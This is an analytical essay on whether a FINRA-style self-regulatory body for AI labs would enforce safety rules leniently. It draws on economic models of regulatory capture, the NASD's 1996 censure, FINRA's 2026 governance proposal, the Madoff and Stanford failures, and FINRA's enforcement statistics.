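How much less depends on what the labs themselves stand to lose. Suppose that skipping a test lets a lab release a model early and earn an extra $1 billion, but creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the public $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the lab should run the test. But if the lab is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and it would skip the test if it cared only about money.

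An SRO run by five such labs might require the test. If the disaster would ruin all five, because Congress would shut the industry down, their combined expected loss is $2.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion that one lab gains by skipping the test. If the disaster would ruin only the lab responsible, the combined expected loss is still $500 million, and the SRO would let the lab skip the test. It would do the same if nobody could trace the disaster to an AI model.

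An industry-run body could thus be stricter than a lab acting alone, because it would consider the damage one lab can do to the others. It would still be too lenient whenever most of the harm fell on outsiders and the industry could carry on afterwards.

A government threat could make up for this, but only if the government cared about the public as a whole and could act in time. In the economic model, an investigation comes after a broker has reported a result, and a penalty can still deter cheating. But a penalty after an irreversible disaster is little use if the lab was willing to take the risk, which is why Thomas wants tests before release. The supervising agency would have to threaten to run its own tests on an AI model and block its release.

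### Capture without industry funding

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained more broadly why regulators serve industries. He treated regulation as something that industries want and the political process supplies, and argued that relatively small groups can obtain it.

A small group has an advantage because each member has a lot at stake. A rule worth $1 billion to five labs is worth an average of $200 million to each, which would pay for a lot of lobbying. If the cost is spread over 340 million Americans, each loses about $3, and hardly anyone will call a member of Congress about it.

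Stigler concluded in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Economists now closely associate the article with regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

His theory also applies to government agencies, which is a problem for critics of the FINRA model. If small, well-organized groups tend to get the regulation they want, funding the AI regulator through taxes would not protect it from capture. Critics can reply that an SRO is easier to capture because the industry starts with seats on the board and does not have to lobby for influence.

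Later writers have qualified Stigler's claim. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists five weaknesses, the first being that he "overclaims". In the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a rule may make people safer overall and still protect established companies from competition. Drug companies, for example, have to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. An AI rule that suited the largest labs could likewise improve safety while protecting those labs from competition.

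### One payer among thousands or one among five

The DeMarzo model leaves out funding, but a regulator might hesitate to anger a company that pays much of its budget. If all members paid equal fees, each of 3,400 members would provide 0.03% of the revenue, while each of five labs would provide 20%. If one lab left, the regulator would have to cut its budget by a fifth or charge each remaining lab 25% more.

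This comparison exaggerates the difference, because brokerages do not pay equal fees. An equal share would be about 0.03% with either the 3,394 members FINRA had in 2021 or the 3,184 it had at the end of 2025, according to FINRA (2026). But large firms make up less than 5% of the membership and pay about 67% of the fees, while small firms make up 89% and pay 12%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024). ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Raise Fees Starting in 2025* (2024) gives the number of large firms as 141, so each paid roughly 0.5% of the fees on average.

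The largest firms pay more than that. In an example from the notice, a brokerage with annual revenue of $30 billion owes an income-based fee of $20.1 million at 2024 rates, about 1.5% of the $1,382 million in operating revenue that FINRA (2024) projected for the year. The firm would also owe fees for its trading and staff.

| Payer | Approximate share of the regulator's revenue |
|---|---|
| Average small brokerage | 0.004% |
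| One of 3,400 equal members | 0.03% |
| Average large brokerage | 0.5% |
| Brokerage with $30 billion in revenue, income-based fee only | 1.5% |
| One of twelve equal labs | 8% |
| One of five equal labs | 20% |

A lab's share of its regulator's funding would therefore be closer to 14 times than 680 times the share paid by the biggest kind of brokerage, and the gap is smaller still once the brokerage's other fees are included. The gap would also be smaller if the AI body had "perhaps, a dozen" members, as Thomas expects, or if a levy on computing power funded it, as he later proposed. But if labs' fees depended on revenue, the largest lab could pay well over a fifth of the total.

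FINRA spends 32% of its examination time on large brokerages, which pay two-thirds of the fees, and 57% on small ones. This is weak evidence of favoritism toward large firms, because there are about twenty times as many small firms, and the average large firm still gets roughly twelve times as much examination time as the average small one. FINRA also deliberately charges large firms more so that the cost of regulation does not keep small firms out of the market.

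Paying a large share of a regulator's budget gives a company leverage mainly if it can withhold the money. A brokerage cannot withhold its FINRA fees and stay in business. If FINRA expelled a large brokerage, many of its customers would move to other members, which would then pay FINRA higher fees. The same would be true of AI labs once membership was compulsory. But during the voluntary phase that Hassabis proposed, if five labs funded the regulator equally, any one of them could leave and take a fifth of the budget with it.

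Having few members would also make violations easier to catch. Thomas points out that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff can hide among thousands of brokerages, whereas a regulator with a handful of labs can examine each one closely. Smaller penalties could then be enough to deter violations.

### Whether rivals would keep one another honest

Thomas answers the charge of leniency more directly in his July article: "Members want their rivals scrutinized." Each rule burdens some labs more than others, so some lab will always benefit when the SRO enforces it. This argument is stronger for some rules than for others.

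A rule might delay every new model by a month and cost each of five labs $100 million. Each lab would like the SRO to enforce the rule only against the other four, but the labs cannot all have this. As a group, they can choose strict enforcement, which costs each of them $100 million and leaves their competitive positions unchanged, or lax enforcement, which costs them nothing. If they care only about profit, all five will prefer lax enforcement. In the DeMarzo model, the SRO is also lenient even though the brokers are rivals.

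The labs might choose differently if they also wanted the safety the rule provides. Suppose each lab values the lower risk of an industry-wide disaster at $150 million, but gets that benefit only if all five run the tests. All five would then prefer strict enforcement, and each would want the SRO to watch the others, because skipping the tests would save a lab $100 million if nobody noticed.

Thomas believes the labs are in this position. In his April article he cites Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That fits his account, but a company that simply found the guarantee too expensive might have given the same explanation.

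Rivalry has more effect when a rule hurts only some labs. Suppose a rule on biological risks costs two labs $300 million each, because their models are unusually capable in biology, and costs the other three nothing. Some customers switch, and the three unaffected labs gain $100 million each. Those three have a strong reason to want strict enforcement, as Thomas predicts, and they may notice problems in a rival's public model that the SRO's staff have missed.

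But this depends on who has the votes. If the rule hurt three labs and helped two, most of the industry governors would favor leniency, and the independent governors would have to outvote them. Because the labs would also face each other over later rules, one could agree to overlook a rival's problem in return for the same favor later. Five companies could keep such a bargain more easily than three thousand.

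Even when the rivals want strict enforcement, they may want it for the wrong rules. A lab gains most from a rule that hurts its competitors, whether or not that rule prevents much harm. For example, if all five labs used the same inadequate test for biological risks, none would gain a competitive advantage by asking the SRO to require a better test that cost each lab the same amount.

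## Official findings and whistleblower allegations about FINRA

FINRA's predecessor provides the best evidence that a self-regulatory organization can serve its members at the public's expense. In the early 1990s, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) both regulated brokerages and ran the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC (1996) censured the NASD for failing to enforce federal securities law and its own rules, and attributed the failure partly to the "undue influence" of dealers whom the NASD had a duty to police.

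### How Nasdaq's dealers escaped enforcement

The dealers were market makers, who offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The difference, or spread, was income for them and a cost for investors. Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers quoted many stocks only in even eighths, such as $20¼ and $20½, so the narrowest spread on those stocks was 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them back at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 instead of $125.

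The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had expressly agreed to this. Dealers kept it going by phoning to complain when another dealer narrowed a spread, and some refused to trade with that dealer. In a longer report issued with the order, the SEC (1996) described other abuses by dealers, who shared information about customers' orders with one another, refused to trade at prices they had quoted, and reported trades late.

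The NASD knew about the pricing convention by 1990. At a meeting of its trading committee that June, one member called it an "ethic", and the committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive looked into it, described the pressure on dealers in a memo to top management, and recommended that the NASD protect those who competed on price, but the NASD still did not investigate. In 1994 the press reported on a study by the academics Christie and Schultz that suggested tacit collusion. The NASD responded with public denials and research intended to discredit the idea. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication for $1,000.

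Much of the dealers' influence came from their seats on the NASD's committees. Staff who wanted to bring a disciplinary case needed permission from a committee of industry members, which also judged contested cases and approved settlements. Market-making firms held a majority on the central committees and every seat on a subcommittee that the NASD had set up partly to study spreads. Investors and other brokerages had much less say. The NASD also applied the idea of "customer service" to its regulatory work, and its managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners.

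The NASD was much stricter with a rival group of brokerages, which traded heavily through the Small Order Execution System. This system automatically filled small orders at the dealers' quoted prices. The dealers disliked it and complained repeatedly about the firms that used it. The NASD listed a special phone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and carried out sweeps of those firms. In New York, a committee made up largely of people from market makers' firms encouraged close scrutiny of new applicants who seemed likely to use the system. This scrutiny sometimes delayed their membership substantially.

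In 1994 the small-order firms filed several thousand complaints of their own, alleging that dealers were not honoring their quotes. The committee that reviewed them excluded most of them using criteria that contradicted the NASD's own rule. The SEC also counted the NASD's disciplinary cases against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that includes the larger brokerages.

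| Year | Cases about failing to honor quotes | Cases about trade reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

Enforcement rose sharply in 1995, after the NASD learned that the SEC was concerned about both problems. The economic models of a government threat predict this response, although here the threat became credible only with a federal investigation.

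The 1996 findings are stronger evidence than most because they cover two groups of members that the NASD treated differently. It was lenient with the dealers and strict with their rivals. Both groups paid it, but only the dealers dominated its committees. This fits the DeMarzo model, in which the danger comes from a regulator that puts its members first, not from the fees they pay. It also complicates Thomas's argument that rivals will keep an AI regulator honest. The dealers wanted the NASD to scrutinize their rivals, and it did, but nobody with similar power wanted it to scrutinize the dealers.

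The findings call for caution because no court tested them. The NASD settled without admitting or denying them, and the SEC took no position on whether the small-order firms had broken any rules. The NASD also had a motive that a regulator that did not own a market would lack, because it wanted Nasdaq to win listings from the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC concluded that this rivalry had led the NASD to treat wide spreads as a commercial problem instead of a possible violation.

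As part of the settlement, the NASD agreed to 14 undertakings. At least half the seats on its board and several important committees had to be held by public and non-industry members. NASD staff gained sole discretion over which matters to investigate and prosecute, and the industry committees lost their veto. Lawyers would preside over disciplinary hearings, and internal auditors would report to a committee with a public and non-industry majority. The NASD also had to build an audit trail of orders and trades detailed enough to reconstruct the market. The SEC imposed no fine, because the NASD had committed an extra $100 million over five years to surveillance, examination and enforcement.

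The NASD (1996) replied that it had already become "a very different, and stronger, organization". After a review led by former senator Warren Rudman, it had moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and given its board a non-industry majority. It had also added more than 130 regulatory and enforcement staff.

The SEC did correct the NASD, but only six years after the trading committee discussed the convention, and by then journalists and academics had drawn attention to it. Some of the other abuses were much older. A 1963 study of the securities markets described dealers who failed to honor their quotations.

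### The 2026 request for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public governors, which would undo part of the 1996 settlement. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports the main changes.

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum board size | 25 | 20 |
| Majority | Public governors | Industry governors, by one or two seats |
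| Public share of seats, leaving out the chief executive | 55% (12 of 22) | 42–47% |
| Limit on consecutive service | Six years | Nine years |
| Executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees | No industry majority | Industry majority allowed |
| Audit committee | Public majority and public chair | No change |

The smallest permitted board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The largest would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive.

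FINRA argues that the new structure would be more efficient, bring in firms of more sizes and types, and make better use of industry expertise. It also argues that the reasons for the 1996 safeguards have weakened. The NASD completed its sale of Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA no longer has a stock market to promote. Professional staff now decide which cases to bring, and FINRA describes its adjudication as independent of its members. FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from the undertaking on board and committee seats, but not from the one on the audit committee.

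The sale of Nasdaq answers part of the SEC's case well, because FINRA no longer has a reason to treat a possible violation as a matter of competition with another exchange. But brokerages still have an interest in lenient rules and examinations. Staff control over cases addresses the most serious problem of 1996, the industry committees' veto, and the proposal would not bring that veto back. An industry majority could still weaken enforcement indirectly, through the budget, the choice of chief executive and the content of the rules. FINRA's description of its adjudication is also generous, since two of the three people on a hearing panel normally have industry backgrounds.

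The change to the nominating committee could have the largest effect, because an industry majority there could pick the candidates for the public seats.

Some critics think the public majority is already weaker than it looks. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA) represents lawyers who act for investors in disputes with brokerages. Its *FINRA Governance Review* concluded in 2017, when 13 of the 24 governors were public, that the industry could still exert substantial control over FINRA. PIABA's executive director, Shaw (2026), told Congress in *The Role of Self-Regulatory Organization in U.S. Markets* that FINRA had appointed public governors whom the industry had earlier elected to represent it, and that other public governors had sat on the boards of companies FINRA regulated while serving as governors. If that is right, the number of public governors overstates the public's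 influence, and the proposal would change less than it appears to.

Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, raised nearly the opposite concern in a 2015 paper that Shaw quotes. She worried that FINRA was too independent of the industry, as well as of the government and the public. Both criticisms can be partly right, because a regulator may ignore most of its small members and still listen to a few large ones.

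The SEC published notice of the proposal on November 10, so under its usual 240-day limit it would have until about July 2027 to decide. The request shows that a safeguard against industry control can be temporary, even one the SEC imposed after a documented failure, because FINRA can ask to drop it and the SEC can agree without a vote in Congress. The request is not evidence that FINRA has been lenient.

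### The Madoff and Stanford frauds

FINRA's most expensive failures look less like favoritism. Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money, caused an estimated $64 billion in losses. Allen Stanford sold about $7.2 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. FINRA regularly examined both men's brokerages but uncovered neither fraud.

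In April 2009 FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to review what had gone wrong. Their *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) drew on 60 interviews with FINRA staff and on examination files going back to 2003.

FINRA and its predecessor missed several chances to catch Stanford's fraud. Between 2003 and 2005, the predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources about the certificates of deposit issued by Stanford's bank. One was a five-page letter from the SEC's Fort Worth office explaining why the bank's stated investment strategy could not have produced the returns it was paying. Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates were securities under federal law, and the case ended with a $10,000 fine for advertising violations. FINRA did not open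 a fraud investigation until January 2008, and the Dallas office did not send the SEC's letter to senior management in Washington until December 2008.

Bowsher and colleagues found problems of training, procedure and technology. Some examiners did not know how far their authority extended. FINRA had no criteria for referring serious allegations to senior management and no central database where examiners could see all the complaints about a firm. It spent most of its examination resources on routine visits, which are a poor way to uncover complex fraud. None of these explanations involves favoritism toward Stanford.

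Madoff was harder to catch because he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, and FINRA had no authority to enforce the laws governing investment advisers. According to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, it had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades. But he kept the advisory business on a separate floor, with its own bank accounts, and his firm told FINRA that it had no customer accounts. The committee found no evidence that FINRA had received a whistleblower complaint about the scheme before he confessed.

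FINRA's examiners saw large recurring payments from Madoff's firm to Cohmad, a related brokerage that brought investors into the scheme, and commissions from a London affiliate that now appears to have laundered money. They did not fully investigate either clue. Their routine examinations relied mainly on what each firm told them, so a dishonest firm could easily mislead them.

The SEC, a government agency with authority over investment advisers, also failed to stop Madoff. A review for its inspector general (SEC, 2009) found that its examiners had not obtained trading data from an independent source, which would probably have shown that his trades were fictitious. They had also closed examinations without resolving many issues. In Stanford's case, SEC staff described a possible fraud in 2005, but the agency did not shut down the scheme until February 2009. If industry money and industry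 governors had been the main reason for FINRA's failures, the SEC should have done much better.

This comparison does not clear FINRA completely. The committee consisted of FINRA's own governors, and its lawyers interviewed only current employees. Nobody had asked it to comment on personnel matters, so it was better able to identify a missing database than an improper motive. Madoff, who once chaired Nasdaq, also had unusually close ties to the industry's institutions. Some brokerages were suspicious too. InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers want action on Finra proxy proposals* reports that at least 67% of the votes by member firms supported an inquiry into FINRA officers' involvement with Madoff's companies.

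A lack of skill and authority is the simpler explanation for a regulator's weak training and fraud detection, because the SEC had similar weaknesses without industry governors. A regulator might also neglect these areas because its members prefer it that way, and the DeMarzo model predicts this kind of leniency.

FINRA accepted that its examination program had shortcomings. On the day the review came out, *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum* announced a new Office of Fraud Detection and Market Intelligence. The committee also wanted FINRA to check firms' data against outside sources, such as banks and independent auditors. It wanted FINRA to ask Congress for authority over investment advisers, which more money from a different source would not have provided.

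### Gaps in the SEC's supervision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2012 that the SEC had conducted "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay. According to Shaw, who quotes the audit, the SEC had not reviewed the transparency of FINRA's governance between 2005 and 2010. The SEC told the GAO that it periodically checked whether the board had the required mix of members. But it had not examined conflicts of interest among governors, or whether governors stayed out of decisions in which they had a stake.

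The SEC was thus counting the public seats it had demanded in 1996 but not checking whether they made a difference.

The GAO's later work was more favorable. By 2018 the SEC was inspecting FINRA's governance, and the GAO found that the inspections followed the SEC's internal guidance. The 2012 findings show that supervision can lapse for years even when an agency has ample legal power, but they do not describe how the SEC supervises FINRA today. They also concern how FINRA governed itself, so they do not show whether the SEC was failing to notice leniency in individual cases.

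### Disputes over arbitration

FINRA also runs the arbitration system in which most customers must bring claims against their brokers. Its choice of arbitrators can affect how much its members pay, which makes the conflict of interest unusually direct.

The best-known accusation came from Brian Leggett, an investor who had lost an arbitration against Wells Fargo. In January 2022 a Georgia trial judge threw out the award and found that the company and its lawyer had manipulated the selection of arbitrators. The judge relied partly on the lawyer's statements about an unwritten understanding with FINRA to keep certain arbitrators off his cases. FINRA denied any such agreement, and an outside law firm it hired found no evidence of one. The Georgia Court of Appeals later reversed the judge's decision, so *Leggett v. Wells Fargo* is poor evidence of favoritism.

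PIABA's more recent complaints concern FINRA's stated policies, which are easier to check than a secret agreement. In testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on March 5, 2026, Shaw objected to new qualifications for arbitrators, which FINRA introduced without asking for public comment. Arbitrators generally need a four-year college degree and five years of paid professional experience. Shaw argued that the industry had long wanted such a change and that investors did better with panels that resembled their communities. Shaw also accused FINRA of removing arbitrators from the lists for new cases at brokerages' request merely because of a single ruling against a brokerage.

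In May, PIABA (2026) sent FINRA a 115-page letter opposing most of the proposals in a consultation on arbitration rules. PIABA warned that these would make it easier for firms to have claims dismissed before a hearing and would further shrink the pool of arbitrators.

The removals are the most serious of these complaints. If FINRA removes arbitrators for ruling against brokerages but keeps those who rule against investors, the remaining arbitrators have a reason to favor the industry. Proving that FINRA does this would require comparing how it treats the same kind of request from brokerages and investors. The new qualifications are more ambiguous, because a regulator might want experienced arbitrators for reasons unrelated to its members.

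PIABA has an interest in the outcome because its members represent investors for a living. But its position is more balanced than its language suggests. Shaw supported self-regulation in principle and called FINRA's system "the lesser of two evils" compared with private arbitration, which can cost an investor far more. FINRA and its predecessors had stopped requiring an industry arbitrator on every three-person panel and had limited early motions to dismiss. Those changes helped investors, and a regulator that always served its members would have had little reason to make them.

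### Too lenient or too harsh

Much of the industry complains of the opposite, that FINRA's enforcement is unfair to firms. In July 2025 FINRA hired Paul Eckert, a professor at William & Mary Law School, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement program. They published 24 recommendations on June 30, 2026. The law firm Foley & Lardner has summarized them for companies that may face an investigation.

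Several of the recommendations would limit what FINRA's staff can do. A firm could ask a neutral decision-maker to narrow a demand for information. FINRA would generally have five years to bring a case that did not rest on federal securities law, except for some deliberate frauds that cost customers money. FINRA would also avoid repeating work by the SEC, the Justice Department or state regulators unless its own case would add something. Firms could earn credit for ordinary cooperation, whereas FINRA now gives credit only for "extraordinary" cooperation.

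Other recommendations would make enforcement more transparent by having FINRA publish an enforcement manual, show how a case moves through the organization, and make its disciplinary records easier to search. These changes could help critics who think FINRA is too lenient as much as the firms it investigates.

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, promised to draw on the recommendations but said they would take time to implement. According to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, experts expect firms to get more chances to defend themselves and easier access to credit for cooperating.

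Critics who think FINRA is captured could point out that it commissioned a review of how to treat firms more fairly, not of which offenders it had failed to punish. Eckert and Paredes gathered views from member firms and their lawyers, who know much more about burdensome investigations than about those FINRA never opened. Yet firms would have little reason to complain if FINRA were uniformly lenient. It could also be too harsh about paperwork and too lenient about serious misconduct, in which case both the firms and the critics would be right. The recommendations cannot settle whether FINRA is captured, because a fair process protects innocent firms as well as guilty ones.

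ThinkAdvisor reported that witnesses from both sides at the March hearing wanted the SEC to supervise FINRA more closely, but for different reasons. PIABA wanted more protection for investors. Valerie Mirko, a securities lawyer, wanted the SEC to review and approve every decision to bar a broker or expel a firm, which would add a safeguard for the accused. Mike Nicholas of the Bond Dealers of America welcomed FINRA Forward, the broad reform program FINRA launched in April 2025, but called it "a commitment, not yet a result".

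Shaw described the same program as a "path towards securities industry appeasement". Shaw's explanation was that FINRA seemed to be protecting itself against lawsuits and against Project 2025, a conservative plan for government that proposed abolishing FINRA and moving its work to the SEC. Shaw did not attribute the program to FINRA's dependence on fees. If Shaw is right, an industry's political and legal allies can push a regulator toward leniency even when no firm can withhold its fees. A government agency is open to the same pressure.

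### Warren, Bennett and the whistleblowers

The accusations that Kahn repeated in Fortune are weaker than the official findings. Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticized FINRA for years. In a 2016 letter, she and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, urged FINRA to do more about brokers with records of misconduct. They relied on academic research into how many such brokers kept working, so their letter is only as strong as that research. A purely partisan motive is less likely because senators from both parties signed it.

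Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has criticized its fines. He knows how its staff choose penalties and which arguments firms use to reduce them, and he has seen files that outsiders cannot see. But a former official may compare his successors unfavorably with himself, and Bennett's experience cannot replace a comparison of FINRA's fines with those of other regulators.

The whistleblowers' complaints concern brokers at firms such as JPMorgan. An insider may know that a broker broke the rules and that FINRA took no visible action, but is much less likely to know why. FINRA may have protected a large member, but it may also have lacked evidence, misunderstood the complaint or passed it to another regulator. An internal instruction to drop a case because of the firm's importance would be far better evidence of favoritism. The 1996 findings are convincing partly because the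 SEC had obtained committee records, memos and traders' testimony.

Even a well-documented case would not show how often such failures happen. FINRA worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations with a specific cause in 2025. If it went easy on a firm in 1% of them, that would be about 65 cases a year, and 10% would be about 650. Either rate could produce the few cases that have become public, because outsiders rarely learn about a weak investigation unless an insider talks or, as with Madoff and Stanford, the fraud collapses.

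## What the statistics on FINRA's enforcement show

FINRA punishes far fewer people and firms than it did in 2014. That year it barred or suspended nearly 1,200 individuals and expelled or suspended 23 firms (Eisenberg 2016, *2015 FINRA Enforcement Actions*). In 2025 it barred or suspended 422 individuals and expelled or suspended five firms. These totals are more representative than whistleblowers' stories because they cover all the cases FINRA brought. But they leave out the cases it could have brought and didn't, and if FINRA is lenient, much of that leniency would be in those cases.

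### Fines, bars and expulsions since 2014

InvestmentNews' *Finra restitution to investors triples to $96.2 million in 2015* gives preliminary FINRA figures for 2014 and 2015. The figures for 2016 to 2019 come from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which makes its own yearly count from FINRA's disciplinary reports, news releases and databases. InvestmentNews' *Finra restitutions more than doubled in 2017, disciplinary actions study finds* gives the firm's figures for 2016 and 2017, and ThinkAdvisor (2020) gives those for 2018 and 2019. FINRA's *Key Statistics* covers 2020 to 2024, and the annual report covers 2025. Restitution is money that a firm or broker has to return to harmed customers.

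| Year | Counted by | Disciplinary actions | Fines ($ million) | Restitution ($ million) | Firms expelled | Individuals barred | Individuals suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FINRA | 1,397 | 134.0 | 32.3 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | FINRA | 1,462 | 93.9 | 96.2 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | Eversheds | 1,201 | 176 | – | 24 | 517 | 727 |
| 2017 | Eversheds | 1,008 | 73 | – | 6 | 214 | 413 |
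| 2018 | Eversheds | 638 | – | – | 4 | 211 | 254 |
| 2019 | Eversheds | 591 | – | – | 3 | 198 | 245 |
| 2020 | FINRA | 808 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | FINRA | 782 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 1 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | FINRA | 743 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | FINRA | 610 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | FINRA | 730 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | FINRA | – | 77.6 | 17.1 | 1 | 187 | 235 |

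From 2020, the fines include disgorgement, which is profit an offender must give up. The 2025 figure comes from FINRA's accounts, which use a narrower measure than *Key Statistics* and put the 2024 total at only $65.4 million.

FINRA's and Eversheds' counts of disciplinary actions are not comparable. For 2024, FINRA counted 730 actions and Eversheds counted 552, while the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Enforcement Data for Calendar 2024* gives 544. FINRA's total includes minor rule violations and cases it resolves for stock exchanges under contract. The apparent jump from 591 actions in 2019 to 808 in 2020 is therefore mostly or entirely due to a switch between the two counts.

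Each count falls steeply on its own. FINRA's halved between 2015 and 2024. Eversheds counted 1,344 actions in 2015 and 431 in 2025, a drop of 68%. The 2025 total was 22% lower than the year before, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), though The Wealth Advisor reports a rise in 2024 after eight years of falling totals. One of the sharpest changes in the table may partly reflect a change in what the law firm counted. Eversheds had the number of barred individuals dropping from 517 to 214 in a single year, but FINRA's own figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022 are all higher than 214.

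Fines have followed no clear trend, because a single case can dominate a year. Eversheds counted $75 million in fines for 2025, up from $59 million, but $26 million of that came from the trading app Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Without that case, the total would have fallen to about $49 million. In 2023, the total would have risen 19% even without a $24 million fine against Bank of America, according to Financial Planning's *A 'kinder, gentler' FINRA*. On Eversheds' figures, the average fine per case rose from about $70,000 in 2015 to about $174,000 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

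The law firm's headline for 2025 was that total sanctions had risen 77% to $154 million. This is poor evidence that FINRA became tougher, because the firm's figures cannot be measuring the same thing as FINRA's own. Subtracting fines from the firm's total leaves about $79 million in restitution and disgorgement, whereas FINRA reports $17.1 million in restitution and, in its report on its fines, $3.4 million in disgorgement.

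### Leniency, better compliance or a change of method

FINRA's complaint figures give little support to the idea that cases fell because brokerages behave better. Investors sent FINRA 11,180 complaints in 2022 and about 15,000 in 2025, although the later figure may use a slightly different definition. Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since people also complain about honest brokers who lost them money and about impostors. In 2025 FINRA found more than 550 websites set up to impersonate its member firms or their brokers. But if misconduct had fallen as fast as enforcement, complaints would probably have fallen too.

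The industry also has not shrunk enough to account for the decline. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of member firms fell by about 6%, while the number of individuals barred each year fell by 30%.

A change in FINRA's methods explains more. FINRA warns that its count of formal actions leaves out many investigations it resolved informally or closed without action. In 2025 it expanded its Rapid Remediation Program, which lets firms fix a possible systemic problem informally before FINRA starts a formal review. FINRA sent at least one alert to 70% of its member firms that year and counted 602 alerts as remedied, more than the number of formal cases Eversheds found. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement, compared with 730 in 2014, so those authorities may have penalized some of the misconduct missing from FINRA's totals.

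The drop in 2025 may also have a temporary cause. FINRA merged its enforcement, supervision and market oversight departments that year and offered its staff a voluntary buyout, which could have slowed cases down.

But a change of method can itself be lenient. An informal fix may protect customers sooner than a two-year investigation, but it costs the firm little beyond the fix. This hardly matters for a trade-reporting error that earned nobody any money. But a brokerage that expects a warning instead of a fine for a sales practice that earns it millions has much less reason to obey the rule. FINRA's totals do not separate these two kinds of violation. Some of the Eckert and Paredes recommendations would probably reduce the number of formal cases further.

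Larger fines can make up for fewer cases only up to a point. If FINRA caught a third as many offenders, it would have to triple the average penalty to keep the same deterrent. The typical offender may face a smaller expected penalty now than in 2015. The average fine has risen about two and a half times, which nearly offsets the fall of about two-thirds in the number of cases, but inflation accounts for part of the rise and a few huge fines pull up the average.

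FINRA's funding cannot explain the trend by itself, because brokerages paid for FINRA both in 2015, when it brought 1,462 cases, and in 2024, when it brought half as many. Something else must have contributed, such as a change in FINRA's leadership, its policies or the politics around it. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) connects the 2025 figures with the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, but adds that enforcement rose after the 2008 financial crisis and has fallen steadily over the past decade. Most of the decline therefore came before the current administration. Industry funding could still make FINRA less strict every year than it would otherwise be, and a critic could argue that it makes FINRA quicker to relax enforcement when politicians allow it. The annual totals are not enough to test either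 claim.

### Small firms and large firms

A regulator could be lenient toward its whole industry or only toward its largest members. Large brokerages pay most of FINRA's fees. If this conflict of interest makes FINRA lenient, it should be most lenient toward those firms.

A count by the law firm CSG Law fits this prediction. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that FINRA filed 127 fewer formal actions in 2025 than in 2024, a decline of about 23%. Actions against large firms fell by more than 30%, but actions against small firms rose 27% to 103, the fourth increase in a row. CSG Law also found that since 2020, actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% and those against large firms had fallen by about 32%.

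FINRA disputes the longer comparison. Its spokesperson said there had "most certainly" been no 90% increase and that the real one was far more modest, but gave no number and did not dispute the 27% figure for 2025. CSG Law also has an interest, since it represents brokerages in enforcement cases and ended its analysis by urging small firms to prepare to defend themselves. But Lisa Colone, who leads that practice, is a former chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, and she said there could be legitimate reasons for the increase.

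The trend does not show that a small firm is more likely to face a case than a large one. FINRA has about 2,850 small firms, so 103 actions is about 3.6 per 100 firms. It has 156 large firms, so six actions a year against them would match that rate. Enforcement would look heavier on small firms if actions were counted per broker, because large firms employ most of the industry's brokers.

Factors other than fees could also explain the split. Large brokerages have compliance departments that can respond quickly to an alert, so the shift toward informal fixes would help them most. Small firms often cannot afford to fight a case, so an enforcement team that wanted quick settlements might prefer to target them, and a tax-funded agency would have the same incentive.

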